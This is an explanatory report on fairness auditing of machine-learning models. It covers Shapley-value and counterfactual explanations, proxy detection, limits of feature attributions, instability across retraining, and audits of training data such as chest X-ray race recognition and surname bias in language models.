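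Lundberg and Lee defend Shapley values with a proof. They consider explanations that give each input a number and add the numbers up, and they show that only Shapley values have three properties:

- The contributions and the starting value add up to the score.
- An input that is missing from the record gets zero.
- If a developer changes the model so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution does not fall.

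The proof takes v as given, so the tester still has to choose what to compare the applicant with and how to fill in the inputs that are not yet known.

Exact calculation soon becomes impractical because every extra input doubles the number of sets, and 20 inputs give more than a million. SHAP software therefore usually works from a sample of sets. A much faster exact method exists for models made of decision trees.

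### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted explanations that would help the people affected by a decision to understand it, contest it, or find out what to change. In their example, someone refused a loan on an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have been enough. For the high earner with a poor postcode, the explanation is "a good postcode would have led to approval".

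To find such an explanation, a computer searches for an altered record x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first part is small when the altered record's score is close to the target y′, and the second is small when the altered record is close to the original x. The search raises λ until the score is near enough to the target. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating the distance d by dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies, then adding up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only a few inputs.

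"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" tests its method on a model that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. The method looks for the smallest change to a student's data that would have produced an average prediction. For both Black students in the paper's example, that meant changing their exam score and changing their race to white. For the three white students, only the exam score changed.

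The method also produced odd results before it was adjusted. It gave students fractional and negative values for race until race was restricted to two values. With a cruder measure of distance, it gave one student a target grade-point average of 8.4.

If the closest counterfactual changes someone's race, the model's treatment of that person depends on race. Wachter and colleagues stress that the treatment may still depend on race even if the counterfactual leaves it unchanged. In their example, the explanations for white students never included race, though the same model's explanations for other students did.

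Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistics are probably better than individual explanations for finding systematic bias. But a tester can also count how often each explanation occurs in each group. Of the 50 refused applicants who would have been accepted with a good postcode, 40 belong to group B and 10 to group A. Of the 50 who would have been accepted with a high income, 10 belong to group B and 40 to group A. These counts suggest a problem with postcode that no single explanation would reveal.

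### Attributions to protected attributes and proxies

If a model takes a protected attribute as an input, the obvious test is to look at how much of the output an explanation tool attributes to it. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) point out in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* that a large Shapley value for age or race suggests that the attribute strongly influenced the decision, which may be a legal problem.

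The tester has to check how the company stored an attribute such as race. Developers often split race into several yes-or-no columns, and a racially biased lending model may then raise a white applicant's score both for being white and for not being Black. Hwang and colleagues add up the effects of these columns to get the total effect of race.

Grouping the values can change the result much more. Hwang and colleagues explained a model's income prediction for one person in a US census dataset. Age had the largest weight of any input, at 0.99. They then sorted the ages into 12 bands, replaced each age with the median of its band, and explained the same model's prediction again. Age's weight fell to 0.37, the fifth largest. When they merged white and Black people, or white and Asian people, into one category, the importance of race could fall almost to zero.

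A company worried about a lawsuit could pick whichever grouping looked best without changing the model, so a tester should ask for the original values.

When the protected attribute is not an input, the tester has to combine the attributions of suspected proxies with a check of the data. An input is a likely source of the gap only if it both affects the score and helps predict a person's group. Income has a larger attribution than postcode in the lender's model, but only postcode meets both conditions.

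### Whether an unused attribute can get credit

Some testers try to cover proxies in the same calculation by adding the protected attribute to the inputs to explain, even though the model doesn't use it, and checking whether it gets any credit. The result depends on how they fill in the unknown inputs when calculating v(S).

A tester can fill in an applicant's unknown values independently, by drawing them from all applicants, or respect correlations, by drawing them only from applicants who share the known values. Suppose the tester knows only that an applicant belongs to group B. Under independent replacement, the expected score stays at 0.55 because the tester draws income and postcode from all applicants. If the tester respects correlations, the expected score falls to 0.46, the average in group B, because most people in that group have a poor postcode.

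The table gives the Shapley values for high earners with a poor postcode when group is on the list.

| Method and applicant | Income | Postcode | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, applicant from A or B | +0.225 | −0.175 | 0 |
| Respecting correlations, applicant from B | +0.22 | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| Respecting correlations, applicant from A | +0.23 | −0.23 | +0.05 |

The model scores both applicants 0.60 using the same formula, but an explanation method that respects correlations between features explains the two scores differently. Both explanations attribute part of the score to group, which the formula does not use. For the applicant from B, the explanation also understates how much postcode lowered the score, because it attributes part of that effect to group.

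Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP so that replacement values respect the correlations between inputs, but they allowed independent replacement as an approximation that is easier to compute. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that independent replacement is the right definition, since the purpose is to find out what happens when somebody changes an input to the model. It considers attempts to improve SHAP by respecting correlations a mistake.

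Others disagree and think it is good for an explanation to credit an attribute the model doesn't use, because the attribute has an indirect influence through the inputs that reveal it. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) attributes this view to Adler and colleagues, who are interested in the information an input carries.

A tester could reasonably use either method, depending on the question. Independent replacement is better for testing whether the lender's formula uses group directly, which is the most obvious question in disparate treatment. Respecting correlations can reveal that the score carries information about group, but a court or a journalist could easily misread "group: −0.05" as proof that the lender used group as an input. It seems clearer to report postcode's attribution under independent replacement and, separately, how well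 postcode predicts group.

Both methods have drawbacks. Independent replacement can create impossible people, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The model never learned from such records, so its scores for them may mean little, and a dishonest developer can exploit this. Respecting correlations avoids this problem but requires an estimate of how all the inputs vary together, which is difficult when there are many of them. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods agree only when the inputs are independent, and that the SHAP software for decision trees offers both. A report that says it used SHAP but not which method it chose is therefore incomplete.

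Permutation importance involves a similar choice. An input can be shuffled among everyone or, in a version Fisher and colleagues describe, only among people who match on the other inputs, for example shuffling wealth among people of the same age. Both versions assign no importance to an attribute the model doesn't use, because shuffling it can't change the model's accuracy.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers another method, in which the tester imagines setting an input's value, rather than learning it, and lets the inputs that depend on it change too. If belonging to B affects where people can live, group gets credit for its effect on postcode, but it gets none if the two are linked in some other way. However, the tester must already know what causes what, which a table of applicants doesn't show.

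### Splitting a gap between groups

Explanations of individual scores can also show where a gap between groups comes from. The tester calculates every applicant's Shapley values, averages them within each group and subtracts one group's averages from the other's. At the lender, the average score is 0.64 in group A and 0.46 in group B. Under independent replacement, postcode contributes an average of +0.09 in A and −0.09 in B, while income's average contribution is zero in both. Postcode therefore accounts for the whole gap of 0.18. The same calculation on the decisions attributes the whole 30-point gap in approvals to postcode.

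Amri-Jouidel and colleagues apply this idea to error rates. They trained a model on the Census Income (Adult) data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year from their age, years of education, weekly working hours and marital status. They compared how often it correctly identified high earners among men and women. After dividing each rate by 0.5, the rate for random guessing, they found a gap of 0.482 in men's favour. This means the model identified high-earning men about 24 percentage points more often than high-earning women.

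Their Shapley values split the gap as follows:

| Input | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|
| Age | +0.430 |
| Weekly hours | +0.281 |
| Years of education | +0.067 |
| Marital status | −0.296 |
| Total | 0.482 |

Age and hours widened the gap, and marital status narrowed it. Education's contribution was too small to distinguish from chance. If marital status had closed the gap completely, comparing error rates would have shown no difference, but splitting the gap by feature would still have shown the biases that cancelled out.

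The size of each input's contribution depends on the rule used to divide the gap. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues also tried the "equal surplus" rule, which credits each input with the effect it has alone and divides the remainder equally. The total stayed the same, but the contribution of age rose to +0.817 and that of education changed from +0.067 to −0.152. Under all five rules they tried, age and hours widened the gap and marital status narrowed it, so the directions of those three contributions are more trustworthy than their sizes.

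An input's contribution to a gap also doesn't show whether the developer should remove that input. Age contributed 0.424 to the men's figure and almost nothing to the women's, so making the model rely less on age would probably narrow the gap by recognising fewer high-earning men, without helping women. By this accounting, marital status helped women more than men, so removing it could widen the gap. This is possible even though marital status is a proxy for sex in these data, and Pelegrina, Siraj and colleagues earlier identified it as the main source of unfairness. The developer would have to retrain the model without marital status and measure the gap again to find out.

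## What feature attributions cannot show about discrimination

### No credit, but unequal outcomes

A model can treat groups differently even when an explanation tool gives the protected attribute no credit. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) shows this with an example.

In a simplified version, the model's only input, X, equals −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The protected attribute Z is X², so people with an X of 0 belong to one group and people with an X of −1 or 1 belong to the other. The model selects anyone whose X is above 0. The tester computes attributions for both X and Z, filling in any unknown value independently of the known one.

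| X | Group | Decision | Credit to X | Credit to Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Z = 1 | Select | +0.67 | 0 |
| 0 | Z = 0 | Refuse | −0.33 | 0 |
| −1 | Z = 1 | Refuse | −0.33 | 0 |

Z gets an attribution of zero because changing it never changes the model's output. But the model selects half of the group with Z = 1 and nobody from the group with Z = 0.

A tester who respected the correlations between features would notice a difference between the groups here, because Z would get +0.08 credit in one and −0.17 in the other. But even that method fails on the original example, where X is −2, −1, 1 or 2, Z is again X², and the model's score rises linearly with X. Both groups have the same average score, so learning someone's group does not change the expected score, and Z gets zero credit whichever way the tester fills in the unknown values. Yet if the organisation selected only people with X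 = 2, it would take half of one group and none of the other.

Mougan and colleagues also prove that if a model is linear and all its inputs are independent of one another, an attribute that gets zero credit for everyone has no relation to the score. But testers usually worry about proxies, and this result doesn't cover them, because an input that is independent of the attribute can't be a proxy for it.

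*FairLint-DL* (2026), which presents a tool for finding bias in neural networks, describes a network trained on the Adult census data. Race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010, yet the impact ratio across racial groups was 0.564, well below the four-fifths threshold. The likely explanation is that other inputs carried information about race.

The simplest remedy is to split the gap between the groups by input, as in the lender's case. In the table, this attributes the whole gap of 50 percentage points to X. The split works there because the table explains the decision rather than the score. In the four-value example, an explanation of the score would show no average difference between the groups for any input.

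### Guessing a person's group from the attributions

Mougan and colleagues propose a more thorough test. They calculate the Shapley values of the model's inputs for many people and train a second model, the inspector, to predict each person's group from those values. They score the inspector on the same scale as Ceccon and colleagues' proxy tests, where 0.5 is no better than chance. In the table's example, the best possible inspector would score 0.75.

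A model's output is the sum of its average output and the feature attributions, so if the attributions carry no information about group membership, the output can't either. But the attributions can carry such information even when the output doesn't, because a group's advantage on one input can cancel out its disadvantage on another. Testing the attributions for information about group membership is therefore stricter than comparing outcomes.

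It is debatable whether failing this test amounts to unequal treatment, as Mougan and colleagues say it does. In their example of such cancelling, the model uses the same formula, X₁ + X₂, for everybody. If one group of job applicants has more experience and the other has more education, an employer who weights both equally for every applicant will fail the test, though many people would call this equal treatment. On US census data about income, the inspector could distinguish racial groups, and education was one of the inputs that helped it most. Whether that is a problem depends on why the groups differ in education and whether education matters for the decision.

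A model can also pass the inspection even though its scores differ between groups. Ferrara, one of the paper's co-authors, reprints an example in which a model subtracts one coin flip from another. The people whose two flips match form one group, and everyone else forms the other. Each input's attributions have the same distribution in both groups, but the matching group always scores 0 and the other group always scores 1 or −1. An inspector can detect this difference only from the two attributions together. Logistic regression, the simple method that Mougan and colleagues chose for their inspectors, would do no better than guessing, because it only adds up a separate effect for each attribution.

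### Predicting what the model would do

Testers often want to know how a model would respond to a change, such as whether an applicant would score lower if she were a few years older. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large class of attribution methods, inferring the answer from the attribution for age can be no better than guessing.

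The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if a person's attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for that person and its average output for the comparison group. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method often used on neural networks.

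A small example shows why these properties don't help. Two models score people by age alone. The applicant is 40, and the comparison group has two people, aged 20 and 60. Each model's score changes linearly between the ages in the table.

| Age | 20 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, model 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Score, model 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The comparison group averages 0.3 under both models, so a complete method must give age an attribution of +0.2 in each case. But being slightly older would raise the applicant's score under model 1 and lower it under model 2. A developer could also make the attribution zero by changing the model to score both people in the comparison group at 0.5, while leaving its scores between the ages of 35 and 45 unchanged. An attribution of zero therefore doesn't mean that the model ignores age.

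The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. Suppose a tester uses only the attributions to decide which of two ways a model behaves near a particular person. Whatever rule the tester uses, its worst-case chance of being right when the first answer is true and its worst-case chance when the second is true add up to at most 1, the same total as a coin toss.

The proof requires an input that takes a range of values, a comparison group with some members outside the range the tester is asking about, and models flexible enough to behave one way near the person and another way further away. Neural networks usually have this flexibility, but linear models do not, and SHAP describes linear models correctly. The theorem does not directly cover an input with only two values, such as the lender's postcode, so it is more relevant to age or income than to a yes-or-no record of disability.

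The theorem concerns the worst case, and models trained on real data could be better behaved, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether raising it increased the output and whether the output was sensitive to it at all. They then tried to predict both results from attributions. Predictions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guesswork in almost every case. LIME and the model's local slope did much better on some of the tabular datasets but not on the images, and a tester could not have known beforehand which method would work.

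Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that testers decide exactly what they want to know and then run the model to find out. For example, a tester can check whether a higher age would lower an applicant's score by entering higher ages and comparing the results. This takes many more runs when many inputs may change at once. If some combination of 5% changes to ten inputs could move the output by more than 1%, they estimate that a tester would need about 20,000 runs to have a 90% chance of detecting it. Their estimate assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change.

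A later paper, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), proves that SHAP, local slopes and counterfactual explanations are uninformative when the model could be arbitrarily complex, but can become informative if its complexity is limited and the person reading the explanation knows the limit. A lender that wants a regulator to rely on its attributions should therefore also disclose what kind of model they explain.

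### Rankings that change with retraining

Companies retrain their models, and a list of the most important inputs may not survive this even when the data stay the same. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can have all of these properties:

- Faithful: if a model gives one input more importance than another, the ranking puts that input higher.
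- Stable: the ranking is the same for every retrained version of the model.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of inputs in order, with no ties. (For Bilodeau and colleagues, "complete" meant that the attributions add up.)

The proof is short. Suppose postcode and local house prices carry nearly the same information. Two training runs produce equally accurate models, one that relies more on postcode and one that relies more on house prices. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, say postcode above house prices. A stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to the model that relies more on house prices. Apart from the three definitions, the proof assumes only that training can produce both models.

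This is a realistic assumption for boosted trees, a popular method for tabular data that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) explains that if the first trees happen to use postcode, they remove much of the error that house prices could have corrected, so later trees continue to favour postcode. In an idealised calculation by Caraker and colleagues, a model uses the favoured input 1/(1 − ρ²) times as often as the other, where ρ is the correlation between them. For a correlation of 0.9, that is 5.3 times. In their experiments the ratio was only 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth, so the formula greatly overstates the effect.

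Caraker and colleagues apply their result to fairness audits. Two strongly correlated inputs may be equally important on average even though only one is a proxy for a protected attribute. If an auditor objects to a model whenever the proxy ranks higher than the other input, each training run is about equally likely to lead to either verdict, and audits of two separately trained models will disagree about half the time.

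But two inputs that fit this description are hard to find, because an input that closely tracks a proxy is usually a proxy too. The lender's postcode input has a correlation of 0.6 with group, so any input with a correlation of 0.95 with postcode must have a correlation of at least 0.32 with group. An auditor could therefore add the attributions of the two inputs, and the total should vary less between training runs than their order does.

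To see how common instability is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed, which determines the computer's random choices. They called a dataset unstable if any pair of correlated inputs changed order in more than 10% of the models. By this standard, 52 of the datasets (68%) were unstable.

A dataset counts as unstable if even one pair of inputs has an unstable ranking, so the share of unstable datasets is a poor guide to how much of a typical ranking can be trusted. Only 35% of the datasets with fewer than 20 inputs were unstable, compared with 93% of the larger ones, which have many more pairs. In a separate test on the Adult data, 10 of 91 pairs were unstable. Even highly correlated inputs can have a stable ranking. In data on 32,581 Lending Club loans, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86,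 but age mattered about three times as much and always ranked higher.

Still, an unstable ranking of two features can matter if they are at the top of the list. US lenders must tell refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal. Caraker and colleagues simulated 6,602 refusals using 25 models and five correlated measures of income, and for 43% of the applicants, the main reason depended on which model was used. The most common switch, between salary and bonus, matters little to a charge of discrimination, but a switch between salary and postcode would matter a lot.

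One proposed remedy is to train many models, average the size of each input's SHAP values across them, and report a tie when two inputs can't be separated. In one simulation, averaging over 25 models cut the rate at which correlated inputs changed places in the ranking from 16–19% to 3–4%. But two measurements in a breast cancer dataset still changed places 30% of the time with 25 models and needed 50 for a stable order. The remedy also requires retraining the model, which an outside auditor can rarely do.

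SHAP can still be right about a particular model. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed model has a reproducible ranking. Two auditors who examine the same deployed model with the same comparison group and settings should get the same Shapley values, apart from sampling error. Averaging would be a mistake for explaining why the deployed model refused someone last year, because the average might show a tie between postcode and house prices when that model relied mainly on postcode. Averaging is more useful for conclusions meant to apply beyond one version of the model, such as which inputs a lender's training method tends to favour.

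Language models may have a similar problem. Caraker and colleagues trained five copies of a small language model to judge whether film reviews were positive, and measured each word's importance by how much attention the model gave it. The order of importance varied between copies for 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs. Attention is not a Shapley value, and they call this evidence preliminary. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that an explanation can be faithful to one language model and still be arbitrary, because standard training doesn't tie the model to any particular explanation.

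### Causes and justifications

An attribution describes how a model uses its inputs, not what causes what in the world. Suppose that in one town the poor postcodes flood, and the cost of repairs leaves residents unable to repay their loans. In another town, postcode has no effect on repayment, but people with few savings live in the poor postcodes because rents are low, and their lack of savings leads them to default. Lenders in the two towns could have identical records of income, postcode and repayment, so they could train identical models and get identical attributions. Moving out of the poor postcodes would raise an applicant's score in both towns, but would make the applicant more likely to repay only in the first.

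Popoola and Sheppard (2026) conclude in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, that explanation tools applied to a finished model can never certify that its decision process is fair. They define a fair process as one in which people who are alike in everything relevant to the task get the same pattern of explanations whatever their group. They argue that whether a model meets this standard depends on what would happen if somebody's group were different, which no set of records can settle without assumptions about causes.

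That conclusion is about certifying fairness, and attributions can still provide evidence of unfairness. Together with the data check, the lender's attributions showed that postcode produced the gap between the groups. But they can't establish why postcode and group are linked, which matters if, as some philosophers think, past housing discrimination makes postcode a proxy. Popoola and Sheppard also warn that a company under audit can deliberately make a model's explanations misleading.

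Even a complete account of the causes would not settle whether the lender may use postcode. According to the law article *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025), the answer depends on whether the decision-maker's goal is lawful and on how much the proxy adds compared with the alternatives. An attribution describes only the existing model, so it can't show how well a different model would perform.

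The lender could find out by building a model that uses income alone. High earners repay 80% of the time and low earners 30%, so with the same cut-off of 0.7 the new model would approve every high earner and nobody else.

| | Income and postcode | Income only |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in A | 40 | 50 |
| Approved in B | 10 | 50 |
| Impact ratio | 0.25 | 1 |
| Approved applicants who repay | 50 | 80 |
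| Approved applicants who default | 0 | 20 |
| Right decisions out of 200 | 140 | 150 |

The simpler model closes the gap and gets more decisions right, but it leads to 20 defaults, while the old model led to none. If a default costs the lender more than 1.5 times what it earns from a good loan, the old model is more profitable. A court would then have to decide how much profit a lender should give up to avoid a gap of this size.

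The law article considers a simpler rule that would cap how strongly a model's inputs may act as proxies. Courts would not have to compare models in detail, but a cap of, say, 5% could be too strict or too lenient. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* reports a similar, informal practice among lenders, who often keep green, yellow and red lists of variables, though it is not clear where to draw the lines so that they work for every group.

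## Audits of training data

A lender's green, yellow and red lists depend on measuring how much each input reveals about a person's group membership. A data audit includes that measurement, but the auditor also has to find out who is in the records, what is missing from them and whether the labels are right.

### Counts, gaps and labels

The first step is to count each group and compare its share of the data with its share of the population the model will serve. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) gives such counts for three large collections of chest X-rays. Black patients make up 4.8% of the CheXpert collection, 16.9% of MIMIC-CXR and 46.8% of a collection from Emory University in Atlanta. Each collection may match its own hospital's patients, but if a model trained on CheXpert were used at Emory, the share of Black patients there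 would be almost ten times the share in its training data. Data can also be geographically uneven. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* cites a review of articles from 2015 to 2019, which found that the data for US imaging models came largely from California, Massachusetts and New York, and that 34 states supplied none.

Sample sizes shrink quickly when an audit examines combinations of groups. MIMIC-CXR has 1,935 Asian patients. Gichoya and colleagues set aside 30% of patients for testing, which would put about 580 of them in the test set. Dividing those by sex and into five age bands gives an average of 58 people per cell, and if 5% of them have a particular disease, each cell has about three cases. One missed diagnosis would change a cell's error rate by 33 percentage points. Ferrara proposes calculating the smallest disparity that a test could detect in a group of a given size. If that figure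 is large, finding no gap is very weak evidence that none exists.

The auditor then compares how often each column is blank in each group. A blank can itself be a proxy, as it was for the lender whose applicants from group B had no credit file, but it can also be harmless. In *Reading Race*, the preprint of the X-ray study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) tried to predict CheXpert patients' race from whether the hospital had recorded their body mass index. The predictor scored 0.52, where guessing would score 0.5.

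To compare label error rates between groups, reviewers can re-examine a random sample of records from each group without knowing the group or the original label. If the true error rates were 5% in one group and 10% in the other, they would need about 430 records from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The reviewers need better evidence than the original labelers had, such as bank statements, or they may repeat the same mistakes.

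A label can be free of errors and still measure the wrong thing, as with the costs that the US health algorithm predicted. Auditors can't detect this by counting, so they have to ask what event the label records, who decided that it had happened, and whether it is equally good evidence of the real target in every group.

### Searching for proxies

Like Ceccon and colleagues, the auditor looks for proxies by training a second model to predict the protected attribute from the other inputs. The auditor then tests this model on people it has not seen. The model can predict the attribute even from inputs that seem unrelated to it. For example, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs* that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

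A low score does not rule out a proxy, because a more powerful predictor might have found one. Tests can also raise false alarms. Three of the 13 methods in *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for finding signs of race, sex and age in a model's representation of X-rays, raised an alarm every time on data containing no such signal. An auditor can check for false alarms by shuffling the protected attribute among the records and repeating the test, which should then find nothing.

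In the X-ray study, the best-known search of this kind, Gichoya and colleagues trained image models to predict the race that patients had reported. The models scored 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from hospitals whose images they had never seen, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms. Many people had assumed that models could not tell a patient's race from an X-ray, because radiologists generally cannot.

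To find out how the models recognised race, the researchers then gave models only the information that might explain the result, or removed parts of the images. The table gives some of the scores for recognising Black patients or, in the last two rows, for recognising race generally.

| Information available to the model | Collection | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole X-ray | CheXpert | 0.98 |
| X-ray with the bright areas, such as bone, dimmed | CheXpert | 0.945 |
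| Body mass index only | CheXpert | 0.55 |
| Recorded diseases only | CheXpert | 0.57 |
| Age, sex, diseases and body build | Emory | 0.65 |
| Blurred X-ray | MIMIC-CXR | 0.64–0.72 |

The team also could not trace the signal to any one part of the image. The models could usually predict race almost as well from one ninth of an X-ray as from the whole. When the team filtered out the broad shapes and left only fine texture, the models still did well on images that the team's radiologists could not recognise as X-rays. The team also made heat maps, a kind of feature attribution for images, and covered the areas that the maps marked as important. The models' scores fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. The team concluded that it could not isolate the features responsible.

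A model trained on MIMIC-CXR data with an equal distribution of diseases across races scored only 0.75. This suggests disease explains more than the table implies, although models recognised race well in patients whose X-rays showed no disease.

Later studies link part of the race signal to how hospitals take the images. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite Lotter's finding that technical settings, such as the position from which staff take the X-ray, contribute a lot. *RadDiff* (2026), which describes a tool for comparing sets of X-rays in words, also attributes race prediction largely to non-biological differences. In heart MRI scans, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2024) traced most of the signal to areas outside the heart, such as fat under the skin and flaws in the image. Results differ by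 type of scan. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, models predicted race much less accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, and they seemed to rely on known differences between the patient groups.

If staff tend to X-ray one group lying in bed and another standing up, a data audit can find this difference by comparing the X-ray settings across groups. The difference would be much harder to find by looking at the images.

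### Whether the model uses the proxy

A model that can infer a patient's race does not necessarily use it to make a diagnosis. Banerjee and colleagues took a model trained only to detect disease, froze it, and trained a new final layer to predict race from the model's internal numbers. The new layer scored 0.86 for Black patients. They found this alarming because a radiologist looking at the same images could not tell if the model was misdiagnosing patients based on their race.

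Sutariya and Petersen repeated the exercise with more carefully prepared data. They used only frontal X-rays, kept one image per patient, randomly varied the training images, and tested on equal numbers of cases of each disease from each racial group. The score was 0.64. It is not strictly comparable with the earlier score because the test patients and racial categories differed, but the drop suggests that part of the earlier signal came from how researchers had assembled the data.

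They also tried to remove the signal. On images from a second hospital, the results were as follows.

| Preparation of the image | Race score | Diagnosis score | Average gap in diagnosis score between races |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Everything outside the lungs blanked out | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Cropped to a box around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Contrast enhanced | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

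Blanking out the surroundings removed the most information about race, but it did not shrink the gap between races and it made diagnosis worse. Enhancing the contrast did not change the amount of information about race, yet the gap shrank slightly. The differences between the gaps are small and may be due to chance, but they do not support the idea that less information about race means more equal diagnoses. Cropping looks the most promising because it reduced both the information about race and the gap, with little harm to diagnosis.

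A much larger comparison, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), tested 117 chest X-ray models. In MIMIC-CXR, none had a significant race gap in its ability to rank sick patients above healthy ones, but 107 had a significant gap in false positive rates, as did 54 in CheXpert. When the researchers compared only patients from the same hospital, with the same X-ray view and in the same age band, 88 of the 117 models still had a gap. So the models ranked patients about equally well within each race, but a single cut-off produced more false alarms in one group than in another. The ranking test could have missed small gaps, because in the comparisons within hospitals a race gap typically had to exceed 0.066 to count as significant.

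A search for proxies would have led to the same warning about all these models. It could not have shown which kind of error would differ, or that the cut-off was the place to look.

### From imbalance to behaviour

Other researchers have asked whether imbalances in the data predict a model's behaviour. A model can exaggerate the proportions in its training data instead of reproducing them. Suppose 70 of 100 training pictures of people cooking show women, and the person's sex is hard to make out in similar new pictures. A model that guessed "woman" 70% of the time would be right in 58 of 100 cases on average, while one that always guessed "woman" would be right in 70. A training program that rewards accuracy will therefore favour the second model, which guesses "woman" for all the new pictures even though only 70% of the training pictures show women.

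*Men Also Like Shopping* (2017) showed that real models amplify gender imbalances in their training data. The models it studied choose several linked labels for one picture, such as an activity and the person doing it. To reduce the effect, the paper proposed constraints on the predictions for a whole collection of pictures. How much a model amplifies an imbalance depends partly on how uncertain its predictions are, which a count of the training pictures doesn't reveal.

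The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) gives a rough measure of the associations in training text. It uses the way older language systems represented each word, as a list of numbers learned from that text so that words used in similar contexts had similar numbers. WEAT can measure, for example, whether the numbers for women's names are closer than those for men's names to the numbers for words about family.

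*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, compared WEAT scores with differences between groups in the error rates and predictive value of finished applications. Across hundreds of trained models, the two measures were positively correlated only in very restricted settings. In other settings, they were often uncorrelated or negatively correlated. The paper recommends testing the application itself.

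A reply, *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024), argued that the comparison was unfair because the two measures often concerned different biases. It took the words for WEAT from the application tests and found moderate to high correlations for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but still little or none for detecting hate speech. Even on the pronoun task, when the WEAT score was zero, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) differed by about 0.1 between genders.

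*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that the choice of test data matters in the same way. One measure of a model's internal gender bias correlated strongly with the bias in its output when researchers calculated both on the same dataset, but the correlation disappeared when the internal measure came from a different dataset. A measure may therefore be useful for one well-matched task, but before relying on it for a new task, an auditor would have to test the model's decisions, which the measure was meant to make unnecessary.

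Direct experiments on tabular data support the same conclusion. When Ceccon and colleagues introduced false labels, the gap widened on Adult but did not widen significantly on Compas, whose proxies are weak. Measuring only the labels or only the proxies would therefore have led to the wrong prediction for one of the datasets.

### Language models and undisclosed text

Nearly every step of a data audit is harder with language models. A table of loan applicants has one row per person and a label to check, but a language model learns from an enormous collection of text in which a person may appear in thousands of documents or none, usually without a stated race or age. The developers of the leading models also generally don't disclose what that text contains.

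A model typically learns from general text first and then gets further training on smaller sets of examples, which might include an employer's own hiring decisions. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed and colleagues (2022) studied whether bias from the first stage carries over through the second. In two classification tasks, reducing the model's bias before the second stage did little to reduce discrimination afterward, and the second-stage data better explained the disparities. But the first stage still mattered, because simply rebalancing how often words appeared together in the second dataset did not work either. This is fairly encouraging for an employer, since the second dataset is the one it can inspect.

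If the training text is secret, auditors can still test a model for associations. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight recent language models on 30 Chilean surnames, some of them typical of the country's elite. For each surname, the models divided 100 points among possible social backgrounds, such as attendance at more or less prestigious universities. Every model gave elite surnames more high-status points than common ones. The difference was 62 points in Gemini 3.6 Flash but only 6 in GPT-5.4 Nano, where it could have been due to chance.

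The models then scored applicants whose records were identical except for the surname. In five models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, the effect of an elite surname was below a limit set in advance for counting it as practically zero. The other three results were less precise, but none showed a large advantage. Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and its effect on decisions was 0.20.

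A correlation based on eight models is very uncertain, and this one is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The effects on decisions were also nearly all close to zero, so there was little for the associations to predict. The clearest finding is that a model can have a strong stereotype that barely affects its decisions when the applicant's merits are plain. Results might differ when there is less evidence about the applicant, because stereotypes may fill the gaps, a possibility that other researchers designed earlier tests around.

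The study also found that models with a similar association could differ in whether they acted on it. When free to decline, four of the eight models refused every time to infer status from a surname, while Gemini 3.6 Flash inferred it for every elite surname. Abdullah X relates this to differences in how developers aligned the models. If so, even a complete count of surnames in the original training text would not have predicted which models refused.

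### Auditing without protected attributes

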